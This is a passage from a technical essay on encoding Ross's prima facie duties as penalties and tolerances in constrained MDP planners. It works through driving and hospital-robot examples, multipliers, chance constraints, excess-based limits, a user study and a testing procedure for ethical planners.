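Each verdict becomes an inequality, because the right action should have the lower total penalty. For the six driving cases, one number per duty is enough. The penalty for each degree of violation is 1 for respecting autonomy, 2 for staying in lane, 1 for keeping to the speed limit, 2 for preventing harm and c for preventing collisions. These numbers are calculated from the published cases and are not the Andersons' own.

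| Case | Take control | Leave the driver | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoiding an object | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 | Leave |
| 2. Drifting | 1 | 2 | Take |
| 3. Hospital | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 | Leave |
| 4. Hay bale | 1 + c | 4 + 2c | Take |
| 5. Extreme speeding | 1 | 2 | Take |
| 6. Person ahead | 1 | 2 | Take |

An ordinary weighted sum with the same numbers also fits all six cases. The Andersons cite the failure of linear weights in MedEthEx as a reason for using clauses in GenEth, but whether linear weights fail depends on the dilemma, and they work in the driving example.

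However, the table shows a danger in converting verdicts to penalties. Any c of 0 or more fits the six cases. When the car could swerve around the bale, swerving has a penalty of 3 and staying has a penalty of c, so the arbitrary choice of c decides what the car does. With a person in the road, staying in lane has a penalty of only 2, so the car stays and hits them. A harm penalty of 10 would fit the same six verdicts and make the car swerve. GenEth's clauses give a tie in both situations, which at least shows that a verdict is missing, whereas penalties give a definite answer and hide the gap. A developer would do well to search the learned clauses for pairs of actions where each is preferred to the other, and ask ethicists about those pairs before setting any penalties.

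Other parts of the rule have no direct equivalent in the planner. The rule's minimums apply to the difference between two actions, while φ assigns a penalty to a single state. GenEth leaves time and probability to the software that supplies the scores. The planner handles both itself, so using scores that already account for them would count them twice. The eldercare robot has no task apart from its duties, and keeping its battery charged is one of them, whereas in the planner it would normally belong to the task model.

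The robot also looks for the ethically best action. The Andersons consider this better than only checking whether an action is acceptable, because it can lead a robot to help someone. Svegliato and colleagues' planner checks whether actions are acceptable, so it needs a tolerance. GenEth's cases can't supply one, because an ethicist can say which of two actions is better without saying how much neglect is acceptable.

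## Setting the tolerance and solving for a policy

After defining the duties and penalties, the developer must choose the tolerance τ. A problem with a single decision illustrates the effect of τ and is small enough to solve by hand.

### A delivery with three options

A hospital robot has promised to bring a parcel to the far side of a ward by noon. It can rush through the ward, take a slow route around it and arrive late, or stay where it is and not deliver the parcel.

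| Option | Reward | Penalty | Neglected duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10 | 4 | Non-maleficence, because patients are in the way |
| Slow route | 4 | 1 | Fidelity, because the parcel is late |
| Wait | 0 | 3 | Fidelity, because the parcel never arrives |

Let r, s and w be the probabilities of rushing, taking the slow route and waiting. With a tolerance of 2, the planner has to make 10r + 4s as large as possible while keeping 4r + s + 3w at or below 2. Waiting has a lower reward and a higher penalty than the slow route, so the best policy never waits, and s = 1 − r. The limit then becomes

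4r + (1 − r) ≤ 2

which allows r to be at most 1/3. The best policy rushes one time in three and takes the slow route otherwise, for a value of 10/3 + 8/3 = 6.

| Tolerance | Best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None qualifies | – |
| 1 | Never rush | 4 |
| 2 | Rush one time in three | 6 |
| 3 | Rush two times in three | 8 |
| 4 or more | Always rush | 10 |

A developer can draw up a table like this before choosing a tolerance. It shows the lowest tolerance at which the system is realizable (here 1) and the tolerance above which the limit has no effect (here 4). Between them, each extra unit of tolerance adds 2 units of reward.

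### The multiplier

This exchange rate is called the multiplier of the constraint, written λ. It is also the charge per unit of penalty that makes the two options in the mixture equally good. If the planner subtracts 2 from the reward for every unit of penalty, rushing is worth 10 − 8 = 2, the slow route is worth 4 − 2 = 2, and waiting is worth −6. The charge of 3 at which the corridor robot switched from fast to slow was also a multiplier.

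The multiplier can also be used to prove that no permitted policy earns a reward above 6. For any charge λ, a policy's reward equals its charged value plus λ times its penalty. A permitted policy's charged value is at most the best option's, and its penalty is at most 2. With λ = 1, the best charged value is 6, so no permitted policy can earn more than 6 + 2 = 8. With λ = 3, the bound is 1 + 6 = 7. With λ = 2, it is 2 + 4 = 6, which the mixture achieves. Altman shows in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, under suitable conditions, the lowest such bound equals the value of the best permitted policy.

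A developer can show the multiplier to the hospital. If one unit of reward is one minute saved, a multiplier of 2 means that the robot accepts a penalty of 4 for endangering patients in exchange for saving 8 minutes. If the hospital finds that rate unacceptable, reducing the tolerance from 2 to 1.5 will make the robot rush less often but won't change the rate, and only a tolerance of 1 will stop the trade.

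### Randomized and deterministic policies

If the robot may not randomize, only the slow route qualifies at a tolerance of 2, and the value falls from 6 to 4. The value stays at 4 until the tolerance reaches 4, then rises to 10. No single option has a penalty of exactly 2, so only a mixture can use the whole tolerance of 2.

Even in a longer task, one limit requires randomizing in at most one state. The linear program has one flow constraint per state plus the moral constraint, and some best solution has no more positive counts than constraints. Every state the robot reaches has at least one positive count, for the action taken there, which leaves at most one for a second action in some state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves more generally that with M limits, some best policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. In one of Svegliato and colleagues' solutions,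 for example, the car chooses at random between normal and high speed on its first road in light traffic and follows fixed rules everywhere else.

*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) gives an example of how much randomizing can save. A simulated warehouse robot can drive through a zone where people are picking goods or take a longer way round, under a limit on the probability that a run ends in contact. The program raises its multiplier after each run with a contact and lowers it slightly after each run without one, so the robot alternates between routes. At intermediate limits, alternating had an average cost of 25.49, compared with 29.35 for the best deterministic policy. No fixed route had a contact probability close to the limit, so the deterministic robot had to take a much longer and safer one. The comparison slightly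 favors the mixture, because it met the limit only on average and could exceed it in individual simulations.

Deterministic policies are also harder to find. Suppose a robot passes through three wards and can rush through any of them. Rushing through ward A saves 7 minutes for a penalty of 3, and rushing through B or C saves 4 minutes for a penalty of 2. The tolerance is 4. A robot that may randomize can start with A, which saves the most time per unit of penalty. It rushes through A every time and through B half the time, saving 9 minutes on average. A deterministic robot that starts with A has only 1 unit of tolerance left, too little for another ward, so it saves 7 minutes. It would save 8 by rushing through B and C instead. Checking every combination is easy with three wards, but the number of combinations doubles with each ward added.

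Finding the best deterministic policy under an expected limit is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size. McMahan (2024) explains in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. McMahan gives a polynomial-time method that gets as close to the best value as the developer wants without breaking the limit, but it works for only one limit. With several limits, even finding an approximate answer is NP-hard, so a developer who wants both a separate limit for each duty and a deterministic robot may have to give up one of them.

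### What an expected total hides

A tolerance of 2 permits either a penalty of 2 on every run or a 2% chance of a penalty of 100 and no penalty otherwise. The planner does not distinguish between the two, though most people would.

The limit does restrict bad runs somewhat. Since penalties are never negative, the share of runs with a total of k or more can't exceed τ/k. With a tolerance of 2, at most one run in five can reach a total of 10, and at most one in fifty can reach 100. A developer could use this bound to control bad runs, but the tolerance it requires may be too low for any policy to satisfy. Guaranteeing that at most 1% of runs reach 20 would require a tolerance of 0.2, and no policy for the ward robot satisfies a tolerance below 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a suitable limit on an expected total can imply a limit on a probability,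 but that the two are not equivalent.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example of how much damage can vary between runs. Each time an agent goes left, it gains one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. If the expected damage may be at most c, the best policy that ignores the past goes left with probability c/(1 + c), which is 5/6 for a limit of 5. One run in six then does no damage, about a third do more than 5 units, and 13% do more than 10. An agent that always went left exactly five times would earn the same average reward and do 5 units of damage every time. A limit on expected damage permits this steadier policy but doesn't favor it over the first.

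Averaging also lets harmless runs offset harmful ones. Suppose half of the ward robot's deliveries go through an empty ward, where rushing has no penalty. With a tolerance of 2, the robot can rush through the occupied ward every time, because its average penalty is half of 4, or 2. The patients there face three times as much rushing as before, only because another ward is empty. Nashed and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on fairness that a constraint on expected behaviour may give no guarantee about individual decisions.

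The same example shows why a robot should be careful about replanning. If it arrived at the occupied ward and solved the problem again with a tolerance of 2, it would rush only one time in three, although the original plan was to rush every time. This can't happen in ordinary MDPs, because the rest of a best plan is still best from any state the robot reaches (Bellman's principle of optimality). *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that the only best policy can violate this principle when the limits are on expected frequencies, but not when they are on each run.

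Replanning can also be too permissive, because a robot that resets its tolerance at every step could exceed the original tolerance many times over.

### Why a large penalty is not a ban

No finite penalty reduces the permitted chance of a violation to zero. With a tolerance of 2, raising the penalty from 100 to 10,000 reduces that chance from 2% to 0.02%. A very large penalty can also rule out every policy. If even the most careful policy has a 0.1% chance of the violation, a penalty of 10,000 adds 10 to its expected total, so no policy satisfies a tolerance of 2.

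Svegliato and colleagues' constraint for divine command theory does impose a ban, but it is often too strict. A robot that slips sideways once in a thousand moves could never pass close to a person if touching someone were forbidden.

Where zero is unattainable, the developer can add a separate row that counts 1 for each entry into a forbidden state, with a limit of, say, 0.001. Without discounting, this limit also keeps the probability of ever entering a forbidden state at or below 0.001, because that probability is never greater than the expected number of entries (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*). If the state also records whether an entry has already occurred, the row can count only the first entry, and the expected count then equals the probability.

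### Other kinds of limit

The ward robot behaves quite differently under different kinds of limit, even though the numbers look similar.

| Limit | How often the robot rushes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total penalty at most 2 | One time in three | 6 |
| Expected penalty at most 1 for each duty | One time in four | 5.5 |
| Total penalty above 2 in at most 10% of runs | One time in ten | 4.6 |
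| Total penalty never above 2 | Never | 4 |

With a separate limit for each duty, as in the second row of the table, the slow route uses only 0.75 of the allowance for late parcels, and the robot can't use the remaining 0.25 to endanger patients. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further by training robots with constraints instead of a reward function. Its constraints can apply at a single moment, such as a requirement on the robot's final pose, or over a whole run, such as a requirement not to hit an obstacle. Each can limit either an expected value or a probability.

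A limit on the probability that the total penalty exceeds a threshold is easier to explain to the people affected than a limit on the expected total. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026), a paper on choosing sequences of treatments, points out that an operator can state this probability in advance and be held to it. But it is harder to plan with because, unlike an expected total, this probability is not a sum of contributions from each step. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of a penalty of 1 in each of two corridors. The expected total is 0.2 whether or not the penalties are independent. The chance that the total exceeds 1 is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they always occur together.

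In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) deal with this by adding the remaining budget to the state. Each kind of cost has its own budget and its own permitted probability of exceeding it. They round each cost up and the starting budget down, so rounding can't make a violating policy appear to comply, though it excludes some policies that would have complied. With whole-number penalties and a budget of 20, the delivery robot model with a promise record would grow from 1,300 states to 28,600, because each state would need 21 versions for the remaining budget and one for "exceeded". Lu and Yi assume a suitable planning program is available and do not claim it will be fast.

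This kind of limit also has a moral weakness, because it ignores the size of the excess. In the runs allowed to exceed 2, a total of 400 counts the same as a total of 4. Once a robot has exceeded its budget, the limit gives it no reason to be careful, so a developer would probably want to keep a limit on the expected total as well.

A limit on every run removes this problem. McMahan distinguishes a limit on the final total from one on the running total at every step, but the two are the same when penalties are never negative, because the running total never falls. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that under such a limit, if a randomized solution exists, so does a deterministic one of equal value. The planning problem is NP-complete even with one state and two actions, and with two or more limits it is NP-hard just to find a policy that complies. Limits on each run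 also avoid the conflict with Bellman's principle described in *On constrained Markov decision processes*. But any possible accident counts, however unlikely, so in a hospital full of people there may be no policy that satisfies these limits.

A total within the limit can still include a single serious violation. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore sets a cost threshold for each step, based on the remaining budget, the time left and the context, and replaces any proposed action that exceeds it.

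### Neglect for speed and neglect for a stronger duty

None of these limits depends on why a duty is neglected, but Ross allows a prima facie duty to go unmet only when a stronger duty opposes it. The tolerance departs from this rule in two ways.

The tolerance permits the robot to neglect duties for the sake of its task. If the penalties are right, the slow route is the ward robot's duty proper, because it has the lowest penalty of the three options. Yet with a tolerance of 2, the robot rushes past patients one time in three and gains only reward by doing so. If a faster delivery is also good for the person waiting, then the delay neglects a duty of beneficence, and the penalty for the slow route should already include that neglect.

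Neglecting a duty counts against the tolerance even when a stronger duty justifies the neglect. Arriving late is right here, but it uses up 1 unit of tolerance, the same as if the robot had dawdled for no reason. With a tolerance of 0.5, the encoding classifies every act available to the robot as immoral, including the right one.

### Charging only the excess

A possible fix is to count only the amount by which each option's penalty exceeds the lowest one available. The lowest penalty in the ward is 1, so rushing has an excess of 3, the slow route 0 and waiting 2. Carrying out the duty proper then adds nothing toward the limit. If the limit on the expected excess is 0, the robot always takes the slow route, and reward matters only for choosing among options that tie for the lowest penalty.

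For a single decision, this repair only shifts the scale. An excess limit of 1 allows the robot to rush one time in three, as a tolerance of 2 did. It becomes useful when the robot faces situations that differ in how much neglect is unavoidable. Two of MedEthEx's patients show this, with the penalties calculated earlier from the published cases.

| Patient | Penalty for accepting the refusal | Penalty for trying again | Excess for accepting | Excess for trying again |
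|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Denies having cancer | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

An excess limit of 0 gives the right decision for both patients, which no single tolerance on the total penalty could do.

The repair depends on the quality of the penalties, and because the encoding gives no credit for fulfilled duties, the option with the lowest penalty will sometimes be the wrong one. The repair also requires all the penalties to be in a common unit. Separate limits for each duty can't replace that unit, because they don't determine whether one duty outweighed another.

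### Excess over many steps

The obvious extension, working out the excess at each step, creates a loophole. Suppose the robot can accept a second delivery when it has time for only one, and breaking either promise has a penalty of 5. Accepting has no immediate penalty. When the deadlines arrive, every option has a penalty of at least 5, so breaking one promise has no excess, and the robot can overpromise without exceeding the tolerance at any step.

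To close the loophole, the excess has to include what an action makes unavoidable later. Let J*(s) be the lowest expected total penalty that any policy can achieve from state s. The excess of action a in state s is then

Σ T(s, a, s′) × [p(s′) + J*(s′)] − J*(s)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. This is the amount the action adds to the expected total if the robot does as well as possible from then on. Accepting the second delivery now has an excess of 5, because it makes a broken promise inevitable, and breaking that promise later adds nothing further.

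Adding up these amounts over a run cancels the J* terms for the intermediate states. The expected total excess is then J − J* at the start, provided that J and J* both discount penalties in the same way as the linear program. A developer can therefore find the lowest achievable expected penalty, as in the check for realizability, and set the tolerance to that number plus whatever excess is acceptable, without computing the excess of every action.

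Under this scheme, a robot that justifiably neglects a duty still owes amends. In the earlier example of the robot that finds someone on the floor, the excess is 0 for helping and then making amends promptly, 11 for passing by, and 26 for helping but never making amends. With an excess limit of 0, the robot has to help and then go straight to the person it let down, and nobody has to work out beforehand that the right tolerance is 9.

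The calculation is easy, but it relies on a model of everything that might follow from an action. Ross thought nobody could have such knowledge, since any act has countless effects on countless people. He also held that the right act is the one an all-knowing person would see to be right, and that someone who reasonably does something else has not acted rightly but is not to blame. The excess is closer to his standard for blame, because it compares options by their expected penalties at the time of the choice. A robot that takes the slow route and injures someone through bad luck therefore has an excess of 0.

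A more practical difficulty is that doing nothing may have the lowest penalty, as it did for the car that could stay at home. An excess limit of 0 then forbids any trip with even a slight risk of neglecting a duty. The ward robot avoids this problem only because failing to deliver has a penalty of 3. With such a strict limit, the developer has to include duties that penalize the robot for not doing its job.

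### The case for some tolerance

A defender of the tolerance could argue that it allows for errors in the model. Svegliato and colleagues stress that their system is only as good as its model and its ethical context, and Nashed and colleagues note that most MDPs have somewhat inaccurate transition probabilities. If two routes have expected penalties of 1 and 1.05, the difference may be smaller than the error in either figure. It would be odd to require the first route however much worse it was for the task, and an excess limit of 0.05 permits the second.

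The argument does not support a generous tolerance, however, because the planner uses the whole allowance whenever doing so increases the reward, leaving no margin for mistakes. With a tolerance of 2, the ward robot's expected penalty is exactly 2, so any underestimate of the penalty takes it over the limit. If the true penalty for rushing is 5 because the ward is busier than the model assumes, rushing one time in three gives an expected total of 2.33. To allow for this error, the developer should plan as if the penalty were 5, which reduces rushing to one time in four and the value to 5.5. Lu and Yi take this cautious approach with a planner that assumes the worst transition probabilities consistent with its data and aims for a lower probability of excess than the limit allows.

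Minor lapses provide a stronger defence of tolerance. Without any tolerance, a library robot might make a ten-minute detour to avoid a tiny chance of disturbing a reader. Ross could say that the detour is wrong if it keeps someone else waiting, but a developer can't list every small benefit of a prompt delivery. A little tolerance can make up for the benefits that the penalties leave out.

An excess limit can allow serious lapses as well as minor ones, even when it looks small. At 0.3, the ward robot would rush past patients one time in ten. A developer who wants to tolerate only minor lapses needs a separate, much stricter limit on endangering patients.

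## Testing the encoding in driving simulations and with developers

Svegliato and colleagues tested their encoding on a simulated car at three tolerances, and then asked seven experts to use it.

### The simulated city

The car drives between places such as Home, the Train Station and the Office. They are connected by city streets (25 mph limit), county roads (45 mph) and highways (75 mph). When the car turns onto a road, it observes whether pedestrian traffic is light (probability 0.8) or heavy (0.2). It then chooses a speed 10 mph below the limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it. The reward depends only on time. A turn takes 5 seconds, and accelerating by 10 mph takes 2 seconds.

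| Speed | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph below the limit | Neglects smooth operation | Neglects neither duty |
| At the limit | Neglects neither duty | Neglects careful operation |
| 10 mph above the limit | Neglects careful operation | Neglects careful operation |

In both kinds of traffic, the car can drive at some speed without neglecting either duty. The two duties therefore never conflict, and the car neglects one only to save time. This makes the simulation a fair test of the tolerance, but not of how well the encoding handles the conflicts between duties that Ross's theory is about.

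### Prices at three tolerances

The table gives the price of morality, which is the largest loss of value in any state, as a percentage of the value of the best unconstrained policy. Svegliato and colleagues compared the duties with two other encodings. One forbids certain states, and the other only lets the car do what an exemplary driver does in a set of example drives.

| Encoding | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
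|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: driving above the limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Forbidden: the same, and driving at the limit in heavy traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Examples of cautious driving | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| The same, also avoiding highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

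The second row shows the results when the car is forbidden to enter exactly the states in which it neglects careful operation. The duties would lead to the same driving with a tolerance of 0, so this row gives roughly the loss from following them at that tolerance. On the first route, the loss falls by 5.06 percentage points as the tolerance rises from 0 to 3, by another 4.11 from 3 to 6, and by another 4.05 from 6 to 9. The reductions also shrink on the other routes, presumably because the planner first uses its tolerance where it saves the most time.

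The tolerances are hard to interpret without the unpublished penalties. A tolerance of 9 could allow nine violations per trip or only one, depending on the size of the penalties. Such omissions are common in research on self-driving cars. Knox and colleagues found that only one of the ten papers they examined most closely fully described its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step.

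### Where the car uses its tolerance

Svegliato and colleagues illustrate the policy at tolerance 9 with a drive from Home to the Office along Gray Street, Service Road and Sunrise Highway. On Gray Street, the car drives at the speed limit in heavy traffic. In light traffic, it chooses at random between the speed limit and 10 mph above it. On the other two roads, it neglects neither duty. The car therefore uses its whole tolerance to neglect careful operation on Gray Street, and smooth operation doesn't affect it.

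The published speeds suggest why the planner chose Gray Street. The table shows the time the car saves per mile, calculated from those speeds without accounting for acceleration.

| Road | Going 10 mph above the limit in light traffic | Going at the limit in heavy traffic, not 10 mph below |
|---|---|---|
| City street | 41 seconds | 96 seconds |
| County road | 15 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Highway | 6 seconds | 7 seconds |

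The car chooses a speed once per road, so it incurs the penalty once per road, regardless of the road's length. Violations therefore save the most time on long roads with low limits. Gray Street is probably a city street, judging by its name, and is a bad place to neglect careful operation because low limits are often meant to protect pedestrians. A developer could correct this by setting higher penalties on such streets.

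The policy also implies that the unpublished penalty for neglecting careful operation in heavy pedestrian traffic is higher at 10 mph over the speed limit than at the limit. If the penalties depended only on the duty and on pedestrian traffic, a car already neglecting careful operation at the speed limit could go 10 mph faster at no extra penalty, and the planner would make it do so. Instead, the car stays at the speed limit.

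If Gray Street has a 25 mph limit, one can also compare two of the penalties. The planner always accepts the penalty for driving at the limit in heavy traffic, which saves 96 seconds per mile. It is indifferent between accepting and avoiding the penalty for speeding in light traffic, which saves 41 seconds per mile, so the first penalty can be at most about 2.3 times the second. An ethicist could more easily judge whether that ratio is reasonable than whether a tolerance of 9 is.

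### The user study

The seven participants were experts in planning and robotics who had worked with MDPs but had no experience in ethics. Each received a model of the city and had to make the car meet the requirements described earlier (at most one permitted violation per trip on average, and no speeding in heavy traffic). They had to do this in two ways, in random order: by editing the reward function, and by defining duties, penalties and a tolerance.

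Svegliato and colleagues ran each resulting policy ten times from each starting point and counted the violations. Every duty-based policy had exactly one violation and was the fastest that met the requirements. Most reward-based policies had more than one violation or were slower than necessary. Participants took 24 minutes on average to define the duties and 45 minutes to edit the reward.

Editing the reward is a realistic baseline because all eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

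Even so, the requirements favoured the duties, because "at most once on average" is already a limit on an expected total and participants could enter it almost directly. The planner then guaranteed the result that Svegliato and colleagues measured. The study shows that participants could enter the right numbers when someone else had decided what the car should do.

Editing the reward was also difficult because the car had to reach the Office from any starting point. With a fixed reward, the best speed on a road doesn't depend on where the trip began, unless two speeds tie. If a car that starts at the Train Station speeds on Service Road, a car from Home will speed there too, so it can't also speed on Gray Street without committing a second violation. To give every trip exactly one violation, a single reward function would have to put the violation on the last road before the Office, even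 where an earlier one would save more time. The duty-based planner avoids this problem because it solves a separate program for each starting point.

Seven participants are also too few to support firm conclusions about development time, and Svegliato and colleagues report only the averages, not how many participants were faster with the duties. If all seven were, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in 64, and if only six were, one time in eight.

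Ten runs are too few to check that the car never speeds in heavy traffic. A policy that sped in heavy traffic on a quarter of its runs would still have a 6% chance of not doing so in any of the ten. Calculating the probability directly from the policy would be better.

Nobody in the study judged whether the driving was ethical. If a thousand cars made the trip every day, the requirements would allow a thousand violations a day, and residents of Gray Street might object. The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test, by contrast, asked ethicists who had not built the system whether they agreed with its choices.

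Researchers can also measure behaviour against criteria that the designers did not build into the system. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote reward functions for the driving they preferred in a simplified driving task. The researchers then counted seven kinds of violation that they had defined themselves, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. They kept these criteria out of the reward functions, so the design did not guarantee a low count. But they also chose the criteria without asking other road users.

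### The library robot and the software

The library robot in the 2020 paper is a smaller demonstration. Its price of morality is 12.7, or 15.2% of the best unconstrained value, which is therefore about 84. Svegliato and colleagues give one result for one layout and do not report the penalties or the tolerance. As in the driving simulation, the two duties do not conflict, because a longer path satisfies both.

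Both papers use Morality.js, an open-source JavaScript library by the same group. Its dashboard shows the best unconstrained policy in blue and the best moral policy in green. Red tags mark the squares where the two differ, which makes it easy to see what the duties change.

The library is available from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. The example on npm's *morality* page builds a grid with walls and a goal, forbids three squares, then solves the resulting problem. The code will not run as printed because it uses the name "ethics" for both the imported module and a new constant, but renaming the constant fixes this.

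### Use since 2021

Nobody outside the group seems to have repeated the simulations or the user study. In their 2023 paper on fairness, Nashed and colleagues called ethical decision-making systems "still largely imagined" and said they knew of none operating in the real world.

Some researchers still put ethics into the reward. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a self-driving car whose reward is a weighted sum of three terms: basic safety, the learned preferences of human annotators, and optional ethical rules. One of these rules subtracts 100 if the car deliberately drives through a pedestrian to reduce casualties elsewhere. By default, the weight on the ethical rules is 0 and the penalty has no effect, although the paper presents it as large enough to prevent such an action "under any weighting configuration". A separate constraint would not depend on the weight given to the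 ethical rules.

### A procedure for testing a new system

A developer can test a new system more thoroughly than Svegliato and colleagues tested theirs, without much extra work. In an invented example, a car drives one mile each on a city street, a county road and a highway, with the speeds and traffic probabilities given above. The penalty is 1 for speeding in light traffic and 1 for driving at the limit in heavy traffic, and a separate constraint forbids speeding in heavy traffic. The example omits turns, acceleration and discounting.

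The developer should first solve the problem at a range of tolerances.

| Tolerance | Average journey | Where the violations occur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 297 seconds | Nowhere |
| 0.2 | 278 seconds | City street, in heavy traffic |
| 1 | 245 seconds | City street, in all traffic |
| 2 | 229 seconds | City street and county road |
| 3 | 223 seconds | All three roads |

The last column matters as much as the journey times because it shows that the planner uses the first 0.2 units of tolerance to drive at the speed limit on the city street when it is full of pedestrians. The price of morality does not show this. The price can also stay the same while the policy changes, as it did in the lane-merging simulation by Nashed and colleagues. A developer should therefore record the policy at each tolerance and how much of the total penalty comes from each duty.

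Removing one duty at a time is another useful check. Removing the duty of smooth operation would change none of the rows in this table, so that duty is redundant here. Nashed and colleagues ran a similar test on the information in their ethical context, replacing the model of how the car's actions affect other drivers with uniform guesses. The car then never let anyone merge ahead of it, at any tolerance, whereas a utilitarian car with the proper model always gave way at low tolerances.

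The developer should then vary the starting point. At a tolerance of 1, a car that starts on the county road commits its permitted violation there, while a car that starts on the city street obeys both duties on the county road. The result is worse if half of all trips start in each place and one limit covers their average. Cars that start on the city street then average 1.5 violations per trip, and the others average 0.5. The overall average is still 1, so the developer would see the excess only by checking the results for each starting point separately.

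Simulated runs should match the expected totals, and a mismatch usually means a mistake in the code. At a tolerance of 1, this car has exactly one violation on every run. But a simulator that uses the planner's own probabilities can't reveal that those probabilities are wrong. If traffic is heavy 40% of the time, not 20%, the policy for a tolerance of 0.2 will have twice as many violations as intended, while the policy for a tolerance of 1 will still have one per trip. The developer should therefore also run the policies with different traffic figures. Even then, Nashed and colleagues think flaws in such models are nearly impossible to find until the system acts in the real world.

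Finally, people who did not set the penalties should judge the results. Svegliato and colleagues recommend continual feedback from a range of stakeholders, but their experiments did not include any. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a study that separated these roles. Reinforcement learning practitioners had to choose reward functions that matched another person's preferences. The study compared reward functions by how they rank whole runs, and a developer could compare penalties the same way.

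For the car, residents could rank a few complete trips without seeing the penalties. One trip might include driving at 35 mph on a quiet city street, another at 25 mph on the same street when it is crowded, and a third at 85 mph on the highway in light traffic. Under the penalties, all three are equally bad. If the residents disagree, the developer should change the penalties and run the tests again.

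Different groups may rank the trips differently. Svegliato and colleagues suggest that a planner could resolve these conflicts by satisfying several moral principles at once. Each group could have its own penalties and limit, but every added limit makes it more likely that no policy satisfies them all. If none does, the groups would have to negotiate, and they could use the table of tolerances to see how many seconds each concession saves.

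## Whether fixed weights capture Ross's dependence on circumstances

The car's two duties never conflicted in the driving simulation, so the simulation did not test Ross's claim that the stronger duty varies with the circumstances. Whether a planner with fixed weights can capture this variation depends on what the developer fixes.

| Arrangement | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flat weights | One number per duty, charged in full for any neglect | The same penalty for every broken promise |
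| Scaled weights | One number per duty, multiplied by the intensity of the neglect | The Andersons' early program W.D. |
| State penalties | A number φ(δ, s) for each duty in each state | Svegliato and colleagues' planner |
| Learned thresholds | Minimum duty differentials that hold throughout a domain | MedEthEx and GenEth |

### Flat weights

In an invented case, a woman on her way to an appointment finds a stranger with a twisted ankle who needs a lift home. Giving the lift would make her miss the appointment. Most people would say that she should miss it if she has casually agreed to have coffee with a neighbour, but not if she has promised to be a witness at her brother's wedding.

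Let f be the penalty for breaking a promise and b the penalty for leaving someone without help. The coffee verdict requires f to be less than b, and the wedding verdict requires f to be greater than b, so no pair of numbers fits both. Adding a tolerance doesn't help, because it would have to be at least f to let her skip the coffee and less than f to stop her from skipping the wedding.

McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, calls it "wholly plausible" that a duty's stringency varies from one occasion to another, since some promises are solemn and others are easily overridden. Fixed weights cannot represent this variation, so they fail about the simplest test Ross's theory suggests.

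The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ross retells a case of a promise obtained by fraud, which W. A. Pickard-Cambridge used against him in 1932. A rich miser pretends to be a pauper and gets Richard to agree to pay him $100 in six months. Richard then learns the truth. Pickard-Cambridge thought that Richard had no reason to pay, and that Ross's theory implied he did. Ross replied that the two men had talked under an implied agreement to tell each other the truth, and that the promise was void because the miser broke that agreement.

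If Ross is right, fixed weights can handle this case, because failing to keep a void promise neglects no duty. The developer still has to decide which deceptions void a promise, and Ross's reply gives little help. As the encyclopedia points out, people who sell things don't have to disclose everything they know, so Ross needs to explain why the implied agreement covers pretending to be poor. His utilitarian critics can explain this by saying that honouring fraudulent promises generally does no good.

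### Scaled weights

Scaled weights handle the coffee and the wedding easily. Suppose each duty has a weight of 1, and breaking the promise scores 1 for the coffee and 3 for the wedding. If leaving the stranger scores 2, the woman misses the coffee to give the lift, but she doesn't miss the wedding.

Fixed weights also fit Ross's example of a promise worth 1,000 units of good to A and another act worth 1,001 units to B. Suppose each unit of good counts 1 and breaking this promise carries a penalty of 200. Keeping the promise is then right until the gain to B passes 1,200. McNaughton explains this margin by pointing out that, on Ross's view, fidelity is a separate duty from beneficence, so it decides the matter when the goods are equal, and otherwise the extra good must be large enough to outweigh it. A more solemn promise could have a margin of 600.

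Ross might not have liked the sharp turning point at 1,200. He considered a utilitarian who adds something to the 1,000 units because keeping promises strengthens general trust. Ross replied that, on this view, a slightly larger gain from breaking the promise would still justify breaking it, and he doubted that the slightest surplus of good could do so. But he accepted that a much greater good would, so his own theory also needs a turning point, or at least a range in which neither act is clearly more of a duty. His objection makes more sense as a complaint about where the utilitarian puts the turning point and about counting a promise only for its effects.

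It is harder to say where the intensities come from. Ross thought that a promise binds more when it is explicit or recent, because the promiser is then more aware of it and the other person expects more. He thought the value of what was promised also matters. A developer could score all of these factors before knowing the right answer. But someone who scores the wedding 3 only because the wedding ought to win has already made the judgement that the weights were supposed to produce. If the scores can be anything, a fixed weight multiplied by a score can be anything too, so scaled weights are then equivalent to state penalties.

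Scaled weights can fail when the scores don't depend on the verdict. For example, no set of weights fits the Andersons' scores for their four patients.

### Adding separate contributions

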